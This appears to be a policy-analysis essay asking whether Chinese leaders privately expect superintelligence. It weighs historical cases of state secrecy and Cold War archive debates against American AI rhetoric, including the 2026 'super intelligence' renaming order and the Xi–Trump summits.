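Some of the change may have had domestic causes. In December 2018 the State Council removed both Made in China 2025 and public-private partnerships from its list of priorities for local governments, according to Caixin Global's *‘Made in China 2025’ Dropped From List of Local Government Priorities* (2018). Asia Society notes that a former finance minister, Lou Jiwei, publicly called the plan "a waste of money". Still, the sudden stop in May 2018 and the revival a year later fit the trade talks much better than a loss of faith in the policy.

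This is good evidence that Beijing will drop a real priority from a government work report to placate Washington, so leaders who wanted superintelligence might leave it out for the same reason. But the policy was still easy to see, because officials kept naming the industries and funding them. If Beijing were now doing the same with superintelligence, there would probably be substitute phrases and a lot of spending. The obvious substitute is general AI (通用人工智能), which appears in only one clause of the five-year plan.

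### A recruitment drive that moved to local websites

For a decade China openly recruited leading scientists through the Thousand Talents Plan. Participation was not a crime in the United States, but some participants hid their Chinese posts from their American employers, and federal investigators began to pursue them. CSET reports that the Party responded with a gag order.

The government stopped promoting the plan in 2018 and quietly revived it two years later, according to Reuters' *China quietly recruits overseas chip talent as US tightens curbs* (2023). The article draws on three anonymous sources and more than 500 government documents. The industry ministry runs the main replacement, Qiming ("Enlightenment"). Recruits typically get a signing bonus of 3 to 5 million yuan, and some work in sensitive fields such as semiconductors. The programme doesn't publish recruits' names or appear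 on central government websites.

Yet Qiming appears in many other places. The city of Huzhou issued a directive offering employers up to 1.5 million yuan if the programme accepted a candidate they had recommended. The small city of Zhuji reported more than 200 applicants for talent programmes, mainly Qiming, and admitted that only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had come back to China. A university in Beijing named a winner on its website, and recruiters advertised on LinkedIn.

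Thousand Talents is in one respect a closer parallel than the atomic bomb, because a programme to build superintelligence would also have to attract scarce experts, spend public money and involve local officials, who like to report what they have done. Its successor, Qiming, was absent from the central texts but could be found in Huzhou's directives. Even so, Reuters could not establish how many people Qiming had recruited.

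### Going quiet and never having spoken

When officials stop using a name, an analyst can count how often they used it before and find out when they stopped. This was possible with Made in China 2025, and Flyorov was alarmed by a similar change when physics papers stopped appearing. If central texts have never named a subject, the analyst has no earlier mentions to compare with the silence.

| Case | Had central texts named it? | Where else it showed | When outsiders had good evidence |
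|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb programme, 1955 | No, only peaceful atomic energy | Mao's talk with Nehru | The test in 1964 showed the result, and details of the decision came decades later |
| Made in China 2025, after May 2018 | Yes, for three years | Related phrases, budgets, a leaked order | Within weeks |
| Qiming, from about 2020 | No, though they had promoted its predecessor | Local directives, advertisements | About three years after it began |

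The top texts have never mentioned superintelligence. The Politburo mentioned general AI in 2023 but left it out of the 2025 readout, and the term returned in the 2026 plan. That pattern doesn't look like the result of a gag order. *People's Daily* also printed a dialogue on 超级人工智能 (superintelligence) in January 2026, which doesn't look like one either, because the propaganda department's 2018 gag order silenced newspapers along with everyone else.

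China's nuclear bomb and Qiming programmes show that its leaders can pursue something important without naming it in central texts, but both had staff and budgets. A private expectation that superintelligence will arrive needs neither, and a few people could hold it without any directive being issued, even locally. These cases are therefore more useful for judging whether Beijing could be hiding a crash programme than for judging what Xi believes. They suggest that a programme involving many cities would probably leave signs within a few years, and that a small military one might not.

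### What historians found in the communist archives

After the Cold War, historians could compare what communist leaders had said in public with what they had said to each other. Stephen Kotkin, a biographer of Stalin, concluded after years of reading once-secret documents that the leaders meant their Marxist language, which many had assumed was for show. He told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that the records show the communists, Stalin included, "spoke the same way behind closed doors as they did in public". In his view, Stalin held his convictions deeply and acted on them.

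If the same is true of Xi's Politburo, its members talk in private, much as they do in public, about AI applications, chips and keeping AI under human control. Their silence about superintelligence would then be a fair guide to what they think.

Chen Jian (1998), in *Not Yet a Revolution*, found similar evidence in internal Chinese Party documents made public since the 1980s, including Mao's telegrams. When Mao and his colleagues decided to enter the Korean War in October 1950, they discussed the threat to China's border, but Mao put most emphasis on how entering the war would help the revolution's momentum at home and in Asia. The leaders often gave ideological reasons for their policies in private as well as in public.

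Chen Jian also warns that Party editors chose these documents. They left out an important telegram of January 1951 in which Mao misjudged his army's strength and ordered an offensive that contributed to a defeat. A historian using only the Chinese collections would also miss the leaders' hesitation about entering the Korean War. The collections contain a telegram to Stalin, dated October 2, 1950 and in Mao's handwriting, saying that China will send troops. The Russian archives have a message of the same date in which Mao says that many Chinese leaders want to be cautious and that they have not decided. Mao may have drafted the Chinese version but never sent it.

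The Soviet records also have gaps. Only 31 verbatim transcripts of Politburo meetings survive, and Gregory explains in *Lenin's Brain* that they were meant to inform the Party about the leaders' decisions. Speakers who knew that Party members might read their words had a reason to sound orthodox. This weakens Kotkin's finding but doesn't overturn it, because he also drew on many other kinds of documents.

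Sheila Fitzpatrick, another historian of Stalin's Soviet Union, doubts that the archives reveal him at all. In *Just like that*, a review of Kotkin's second volume, Fitzpatrick (2018) describes Stalin's public statements as "often deliberately misleading" and his personal archive as so carefully crafted that it amounts to a work of art. Kotkin reconstructs Stalin's days partly from the newspapers and reports that reached his desk, but she objects that nobody can tell which of them made an impression on him.

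Mark Kramer makes a more general objection in *Ideology and the Cold War* (1999), arguing that leaders may keep their real motives off paper and may not always know them. He tests the point on the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Politburo transcripts show that in May 1968 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned his colleagues that Czechoslovakia was becoming "a second Romania" and that this would be enough to bring down the Warsaw Pact. Moscow publicly justified the invasion in the language of class struggle, which led some scholars to conclude that Soviet leaders had no military worries about the country. The leaders were worried about ideology too, so their public language was sincere but left out their military worries.

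More recent archival work also gives ideology less weight. Sergey Radchenko's 2024 history of Soviet foreign policy, as The Washington Times (2024) summarizes it, treats ideology as something leaders could drop when it was inconvenient.

The critics have the stronger argument about motives, but Kotkin's finding still has some value. It concerns leaders' convictions, and he never claimed that they announced their plans. Mao fits the finding quite well, since he apparently dismissed the bomb in public and in private while secretly building one. An expectation of superintelligence falls somewhere between a conviction and a plan. Leaders who expected superintelligence would probably discuss it among themselves in familiar Marxist terms, perhaps as an enormous leap in the productive forces, and they would have practical reasons to keep the details from foreigners.

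A Soviet episode is closer to a private warning about AI than any of these. On April 1, 1954, Khrushchev received a report based on the views of Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet bomb project, and other scientists. It concluded that within a few years the two sides' arsenals would be able to make life on earth impossible. By September the Soviet Union had softened its position in disarmament talks, accepting that half of the agreed cuts in conventional forces could come before any ban on nuclear weapons. Shen and Xia think the danger may have hastened the talks. Outsiders could have noticed the change of position in 1954, but not the report behind it. A Chinese leader who privately accepted a similar warning about AI might also show it first in what his negotiators would concede.

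### What is known of private views on AI

First-hand accounts of what Chinese insiders say about superintelligence are scarce and weak. Some come from "Track II" dialogues, unofficial meetings where Chinese and American scholars and former officials can speak more freely than diplomats. One participant in such dialogues on AI commented under ChinaTalk's 2025 debate that the meetings suggested "more skeptics than believers", but rightly called this "hardly dispositive". The commenter didn't say how many meetings they had attended or who was there, and the comment predates Xi's speech in Shanghai and the *Qiushi* essay by more than a year. Chinese participants also know that Americans will repeat what they hear, so their remarks may not be candid.

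The experts Xi chooses to hear are better documented. Party officials prepare the Politburo's study sessions carefully, according to a separate ChinaTalk article. One lecturer said preparation took more than three months, and there can be up to three dress rehearsals. Officials fit the lecture to the leader's priorities, so its content may show what Xi already wanted his colleagues to hear.

Both scientists who have lectured the Politburo on AI have spoken about its risks. Gao Wen, who lectured in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper on countermeasures for the security risks of AGI. Zheng Nanning, who lectured in 2025, has said that one of the field's three great challenges is giving machines self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behaviour. Xi also wrote a letter of high praise to Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese participant in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series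 of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. ChinaTalk infers that Xi's chosen experts are more like Geoffrey Hinton, who is worried about AI's risks, than Yann LeCun, who is sceptical of them.

That inference is stronger for the experts than for Xi. Zheng specialises in computer vision and robotics, which suit Beijing's plans for industry, and he has urged scientists neither to believe the hype nor to play down real advances. Yao has trained many of China's best computer scientists, which is enough to explain Xi's letter to him. Fitzpatrick's objection to Kotkin also applies here, because knowing what reached Xi does not show what he made of it. She recounts that in the spring of 1941 Stalin received repeated intelligence reports of a coming German attack and dismissed them as disinformation.

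Xi may have borrowed a phrase from the safety experts. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who has lectured at three study sessions on other subjects, led a report describing AI *safety* as a "global public good". In April 2025 Xi called AI an "international public good". But he was talking about spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries, so if he did borrow the phrase, he left out the concern about safety.

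Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, visited Beijing in July 2023, two months after warning that people might lose control of computers as intelligent as themselves (Fortune, 2023). He travelled as a private citizen, though the BBC's *Xi Jinping meets Henry Kissinger as US seeks to defrost China ties* (2023) noted that he could act as a back channel between the governments. He met Xi on July 20, according to *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Newser reported that officials said he discussed AI on the trip, but they did not say whether he raised it with Xi or with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. The visit makes it likely that someone senior heard the argument about loss of control in 2023, but it doesn't show how they responded.

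That November Xi and President Biden agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House announced that both leaders had "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems". Sheehan pointed out that the Chinese statement was vaguer. If the American account is accurate, Xi had agreed to something more specific than his officials published. The delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, and the two governments released only short summaries. The summits between Xi and Trump in 2026 had public outcomes, but those don't show what Xi said about superintelligence in private.

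A leaked internal speech would be much better evidence than a published text, but no analyst on either side of the debate cites one in which a Chinese leader discusses AGI or superintelligence. The nearest substitute is the excerpt that *Qiushi* printed from Xi's January 2026 speech on future industries. Party editors chose what to include in it, and they can cut a great deal. For example, they cut Xi's 2025 question about whether every province should be developing AI.

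Fuller records may take a long time to appear. Shen and Xia take Mao's words at the January 1955 meeting from an official history of the nuclear industry published in 1987, 32 years later. If the record of a 2026 Politburo discussion of superintelligence took as long to come out, historians would read it in 2058.

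## How American leaders talk, and what the contrast shows

China's official silence about superintelligence stands out partly because Americans talk about it so much. In a podcast episode, *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan describes a particular American focus on AGI and on building "some kind of almost machine god", citing American spending as a sign of it. But companies do most of that spending. The contrast is evidence about Xi's beliefs only if American political leaders also talk this way, and do so because they expect superintelligence.

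### A Manhattan Project, a plan and a post

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, opened the recommendations in its annual report with a call for a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and a Pentagon priority rating that would move those companies' orders ahead of other customers'. It defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence.

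No Chinese body of similar standing is known to have published anything so bold. But the commission can only advise, and Congress didn't create the programme. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who promoted the idea most visibly, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the armed forces. He may have been sincere, but his work for Palantir gave him another reason to want the programme.

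*America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the following spring (2025), cites the recommendation as one of a growing number of calls for the government to help secure frontier AI research. It says that American labs believe they are about to develop superintelligence and "could be right", and that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all of those labs. Even if the Party has, that is poor evidence of what Xi expects, since spies steal valuable technology of every kind.

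Biden's officials worried about China reaching AGI first, but the clearest statement of this came after they had left office. In March 2025 Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein that he expected systems fitting the description of AGI within a few years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He thought they would bring military and intelligence advantages, so staying ahead was fundamental to US national security. This is better evidence of belief than most American talk, because Buchanan gave a rough date and described the consequences he expected.

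Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the nearest American equivalent of a Chinese national plan for AI. The administration declares a race for "global dominance" on the first page and promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. The words "AGI" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the plan. Its recommendations are mostly about regulation, data centres, electricity, chips and exports. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sums up the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations" that hold back American leadership in a "key technology".

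A few weeks later David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". In the prediction he described, the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the best models were clustering around similar scores and the companies kept overtaking each other. Sacks still wanted America to win the race, but he tended to measure winning by market share. Chan attributes a fairly similar view to Chinese policymakers, who also seem to doubt that the first country to reach AGI would keep a permanent lead.

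In 2025, the American government talked constantly about an AI race, while its most prominent AI official publicly rejected the theory under which winning it would be decisive.

### "It's not AI, it's SI"

Trump began using "super intelligence" prominently in September 2026, while arguing that people should worry less about AI. On September 21 he mocked people who had predicted that "we'll all be dead" and insisted that robots would not attack humans any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). The next day he told the United Nations that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence" and promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026).

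Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026) on September 29. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the signing followed a White House summit with leading technology executives. The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Nvidia and others signed a voluntary safety agreement, which ChinaTechNews calls the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment.

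*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) gives the fullest account of the order's wording. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order uses federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of goals people have set. This definition is broad enough that it probably includes spam filters. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended on November 28, but Giella's December 6 article gives only the original definition.

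The order does describe today's best AI systems as doing "much more than imitate or automate" parts of human intelligence, and as opening a new era. But its main example is that they "amplify human ingenuity" in science and medicine. Yang Jianlei, who insisted in a Party journal that AI is a tool of production, could have accepted most of that passage.

Trump's own announcement was looser. In *The Man Who Renames Everything*, Mary Trump (2026) quotes her uncle saying that "the biggest, the smartest, the greatest people anywhere in the world" had changed the name, apparently meaning the executives. He added that Xi had admitted a few days earlier that these were the smartest people in the world at what they do. Mary Trump is a hostile commentator, but the quotation shows how the president explained the change when he was improvising, and he said nothing about machines outthinking people.

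On November 28, when the 60 days ran out, Trump (2026) complained online that Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal* never used the new name. "It's SUPER, not Artificial!" he wrote. According to Giella, he has also called people who keep saying "artificial intelligence" the enemy.

One of Trump's remarks is slightly better evidence of concern about powerful AI than the renaming is, but it contains no forecast. By November 21 he had said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", which jacquesthibs used as the title of a LessWrong post. On December 4 he told reporters that it might sometimes be too super and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". Trump could be thinking of AI that people can't control, and he had just discussed guardrails with Xi. He could also be playing with a word he likes, since he went on to praise the name as more accurate.

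### Two governments, two names for the same talks

Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25, just after Trump's UN speech and before the order. The White House said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If that were true, Xi would have adopted a term that no top Party text uses.

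The Chinese accounts don't support it. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of the visit, including two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta, but no agreement on terminology. The seventh item is a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House called the same talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

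Beijing's foreign ministry did not confirm the American version when it had the chance on September 26. Its spokesperson replied that Beijing took the American position seriously and "respects the U.S. formulation", according to *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The spokesperson added that countries should keep talking and look for consensus because the technology keeps changing. The reply politely avoids agreeing without contradicting Trump a day after a friendly summit, and it commits no Chinese official to using the term.

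In Xinhua's Chinese record of the September 24 talks, one of two autumn summits, both men speak only of 人工智能, artificial intelligence. The record has Trump saying that it concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it. Either he used the old term in the room or Xinhua substituted it for the new one in translation.

When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xinhua's Chinese record did use 超级智能 (superintelligence) in its paragraph on Trump's remarks, but it still used 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) in Xi's. The English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), makes the same distinction. The word has now appeared in an official Chinese account of a meeting that Xi attended, though only in a paraphrase of Trump, who wanted more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence".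 That list suggests something to trade rather than a machine that far exceeds human ability.

Xi himself said much the same about AI both times. In September he wanted the two countries to prevent people from misusing AI and to keep the technology under human control. In November he called for coordination against its security risks, so that AI "always remains under human control", a phrase he had also used in Shanghai in July.

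American accounts of the November meeting are more colourful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not gone into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Outsiders lack private evidence of what Xi expects, and Trump's account provides almost none, because Trump calls all AI superintelligence and the two leaders did not define the term. His account would be equally accurate if they had talked about chatbots and drones.

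### Why Washington produces more bold claims

American politicians need voters' attention, and big claims about AI attract it, whether hopeful or frightening. *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders* (Porter, 2026) reports that in early November, after his party's heavy defeat in the midterm elections, Trump was still praising the "riches" AI would bring, despite growing local opposition. A month later, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Both men were trying to win a public argument, whereas a Politburo member has no comparable opponent to answer and loses no votes by saying nothing.

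Companies also strongly influence the vocabulary. American executives meet the president and warn the public about technology their own firms sell. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that superintelligence was coming soon and urged leaders not to let society be handed over to AI. Officials who repeat such language may believe it, or may just be using the industry's terms. Chinese officials also hear forecasts from company heads but have much less freedom to repeat them.

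Jiang Yuhao, a Chinese scholar who criticized the renaming in the journal *Cultural Aspect*, thinks it is a serious problem that technology giants shape research and government policy through their control of computing power, their donations to universities and their defence contracts. In Jiang's view, the new name also does nothing to overcome AI's practical limits. Spending on AI has not produced broad gains in productivity outside the technology sector, and today's models can't master the unwritten know-how that factory work requires. A Chinese official who agreed would see the American vocabulary as advertising and have no reason to copy it.

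The gap also looks wider because Americans hear Trump think aloud at briefings and read his posts within minutes, while they mostly read Xi's words in texts that officials have drafted and edited. If Chinese officials released transcripts of everything Xi said about AI, some of his remarks might sound as loose as Trump's.

These differences affect how much an observer can learn from leaders' speech in each country. Suppose, for illustration, that an American leader who expects superintelligence within ten years has a 90% chance of using the word in public, and one who doesn't has a 60% chance. An observer who starts with a 20% estimate that the leader expects superintelligence should then raise it only to about 27% on hearing the word. With the numbers used earlier for China, 30% for leaders who expect superintelligence and 5% for those who don't, the same observer should raise the estimate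 to 60%.

If an American president never used the word "superintelligence", the estimate would fall from 20% to about 6%, compared with 16% for silent Chinese leaders. These figures are guesses, but anyone who thinks bold talk is riskier for leaders in Beijing than in Washington should accept that American silence would be more informative than Chinese silence, and that the reverse would be true of talk.

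Even 27% is too high for Trump since September, because he has made the word a synonym for AI. His order works a little like a Chinese *tifa*, a formula approved by the Party. An American agency that now writes "Super Intelligence" is following an instruction, so counting the phrase in federal documents would be as misleading as counting *tifa*.

Compliance is worse than it would be in China, though. According to Giella, the State Department calls an initiative on AI supply chains its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times later on the same page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu guaranteed that the next Congress would reserve "SI" for a large model close to "the high bar of super intelligence" and not use it for ordinary AI. Lieu's objection shows that some American politicians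 still use the term in its strict sense.

### Comparing similar documents

People often set Trump's remarks or an American executive's essay beside a Chinese five-year plan. The fairer comparison is with formal American documents.

| Kind of text or speaker | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy | AI Action Plan, July 2025: neither AGI nor superintelligence | Five-year plan, March 2026: general AI (通用人工智能) once, no superintelligence |
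| Order or cabinet plan on AI | Executive order, December 2025: "leadership" and "dominance" in AI | AI Plus opinions, August 2025: adoption targets, no AGI |
| Leader's major speech | Trump at the UN, September 2026: "super intelligence" as a new name for AI | Xi in Shanghai, July 2026: thinking machines and loss of control |
| Advisory or research body | Congressional commission, November 2024: a race to AGI | Industry ministry's think tank, January 2026: a report discussing AGI |
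| Legislators | Sanders, December 2026: a ban on superintelligence | Some delegates, 2023: an AGI moonshot |
| Company executives | Wang of Meta, 2026: superintelligence is coming soon | Wu of Alibaba, 2025: a road to superintelligence |

In the first row, the Chinese plan contains more about AGI than the American one, but the Chinese term is ambiguous, and a plan covering the whole economy has room to mention many topics in a single clause each. The difference therefore doesn't show that Chinese leaders believe in AGI more than Trump does. The comparison shows that leaving superintelligence out of a national strategy is normal and needs no specifically Chinese explanation.

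The executive orders are similar. The December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), opens by saying that American leadership in AI will promote national and economic security and "dominance across many domains". This is close to Xi's call to win superiority in AI. In June 2026, three months before the renaming, Trump signed another order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), whose title still used the ordinary term.

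Trump did use the Manhattan Project comparison, but for the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI and the national laboratories' data. He made the comparison in the November 2025 order that created the mission. The Energy Department now says the mission will "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". Its latest awards include one project on chemical separations and another on reasoning about what lies underground. Apart from the "Super Intelligence" label, these projects would fit well into China's AI Plus programme.

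An opinion article in The Western Journal goes further and argues that neither the White House nor the Politburo believes in superintelligence. The writer compares American fears that China is racing to build it with the domino theory, the mistaken idea behind the Vietnam War that one communist victory would set off others. The article is right that both governments' behaviour looks more ordinary than the American rhetoric. But it makes the same mistake as people who treat China's silence as proof of disbelief, because formal American documents would probably look much the same even if a few senior officials privately expected superintelligence.

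### What is left of the contrast

Part of the contrast remains, because American officials have publicly debated AGI and superintelligence in the strict sense of both terms. Buchanan told a journalist that AGI was probably only years away, and Sacks wrote that a rapid takeoff was not happening. No Chinese official of similar rank is known to have made either argument publicly. China's top texts therefore lack the sceptics' case as well as the believers'. If Xi thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, he hasn't said so, perhaps because nobody in Chinese politics can make him answer the question.

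Xi asked for human control of AI in July, September and November 2026. Trump called concerns about AI safety a "hoax" and suggested that a president with a high IQ was the only guardrail needed, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Judging by words alone, Xi seems more worried than Trump about losing control of AI, even though Trump is the one who talks about superintelligence. Xi's words also suit his diplomacy and may refer to misuse as much as to runaway machines, so they are only modest evidence of that worry. But they show that a leader can avoid the word "superintelligence" while talking seriously about one of the dangers people associate with it.

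Buchanan's case is also evidence about how often believers stay silent. He worked on Biden's national security memorandum on AI of October 2024, which used the blander term "frontier AI". Less than five months later, he told Klein that AGI would probably arrive within Trump's term. He may have become surer by then, and he was only one adviser. Still, an official who took AGI very seriously helped produce a formal text in ordinary policy language, even though speaking openly about AGI is much less risky in the United States than in China.
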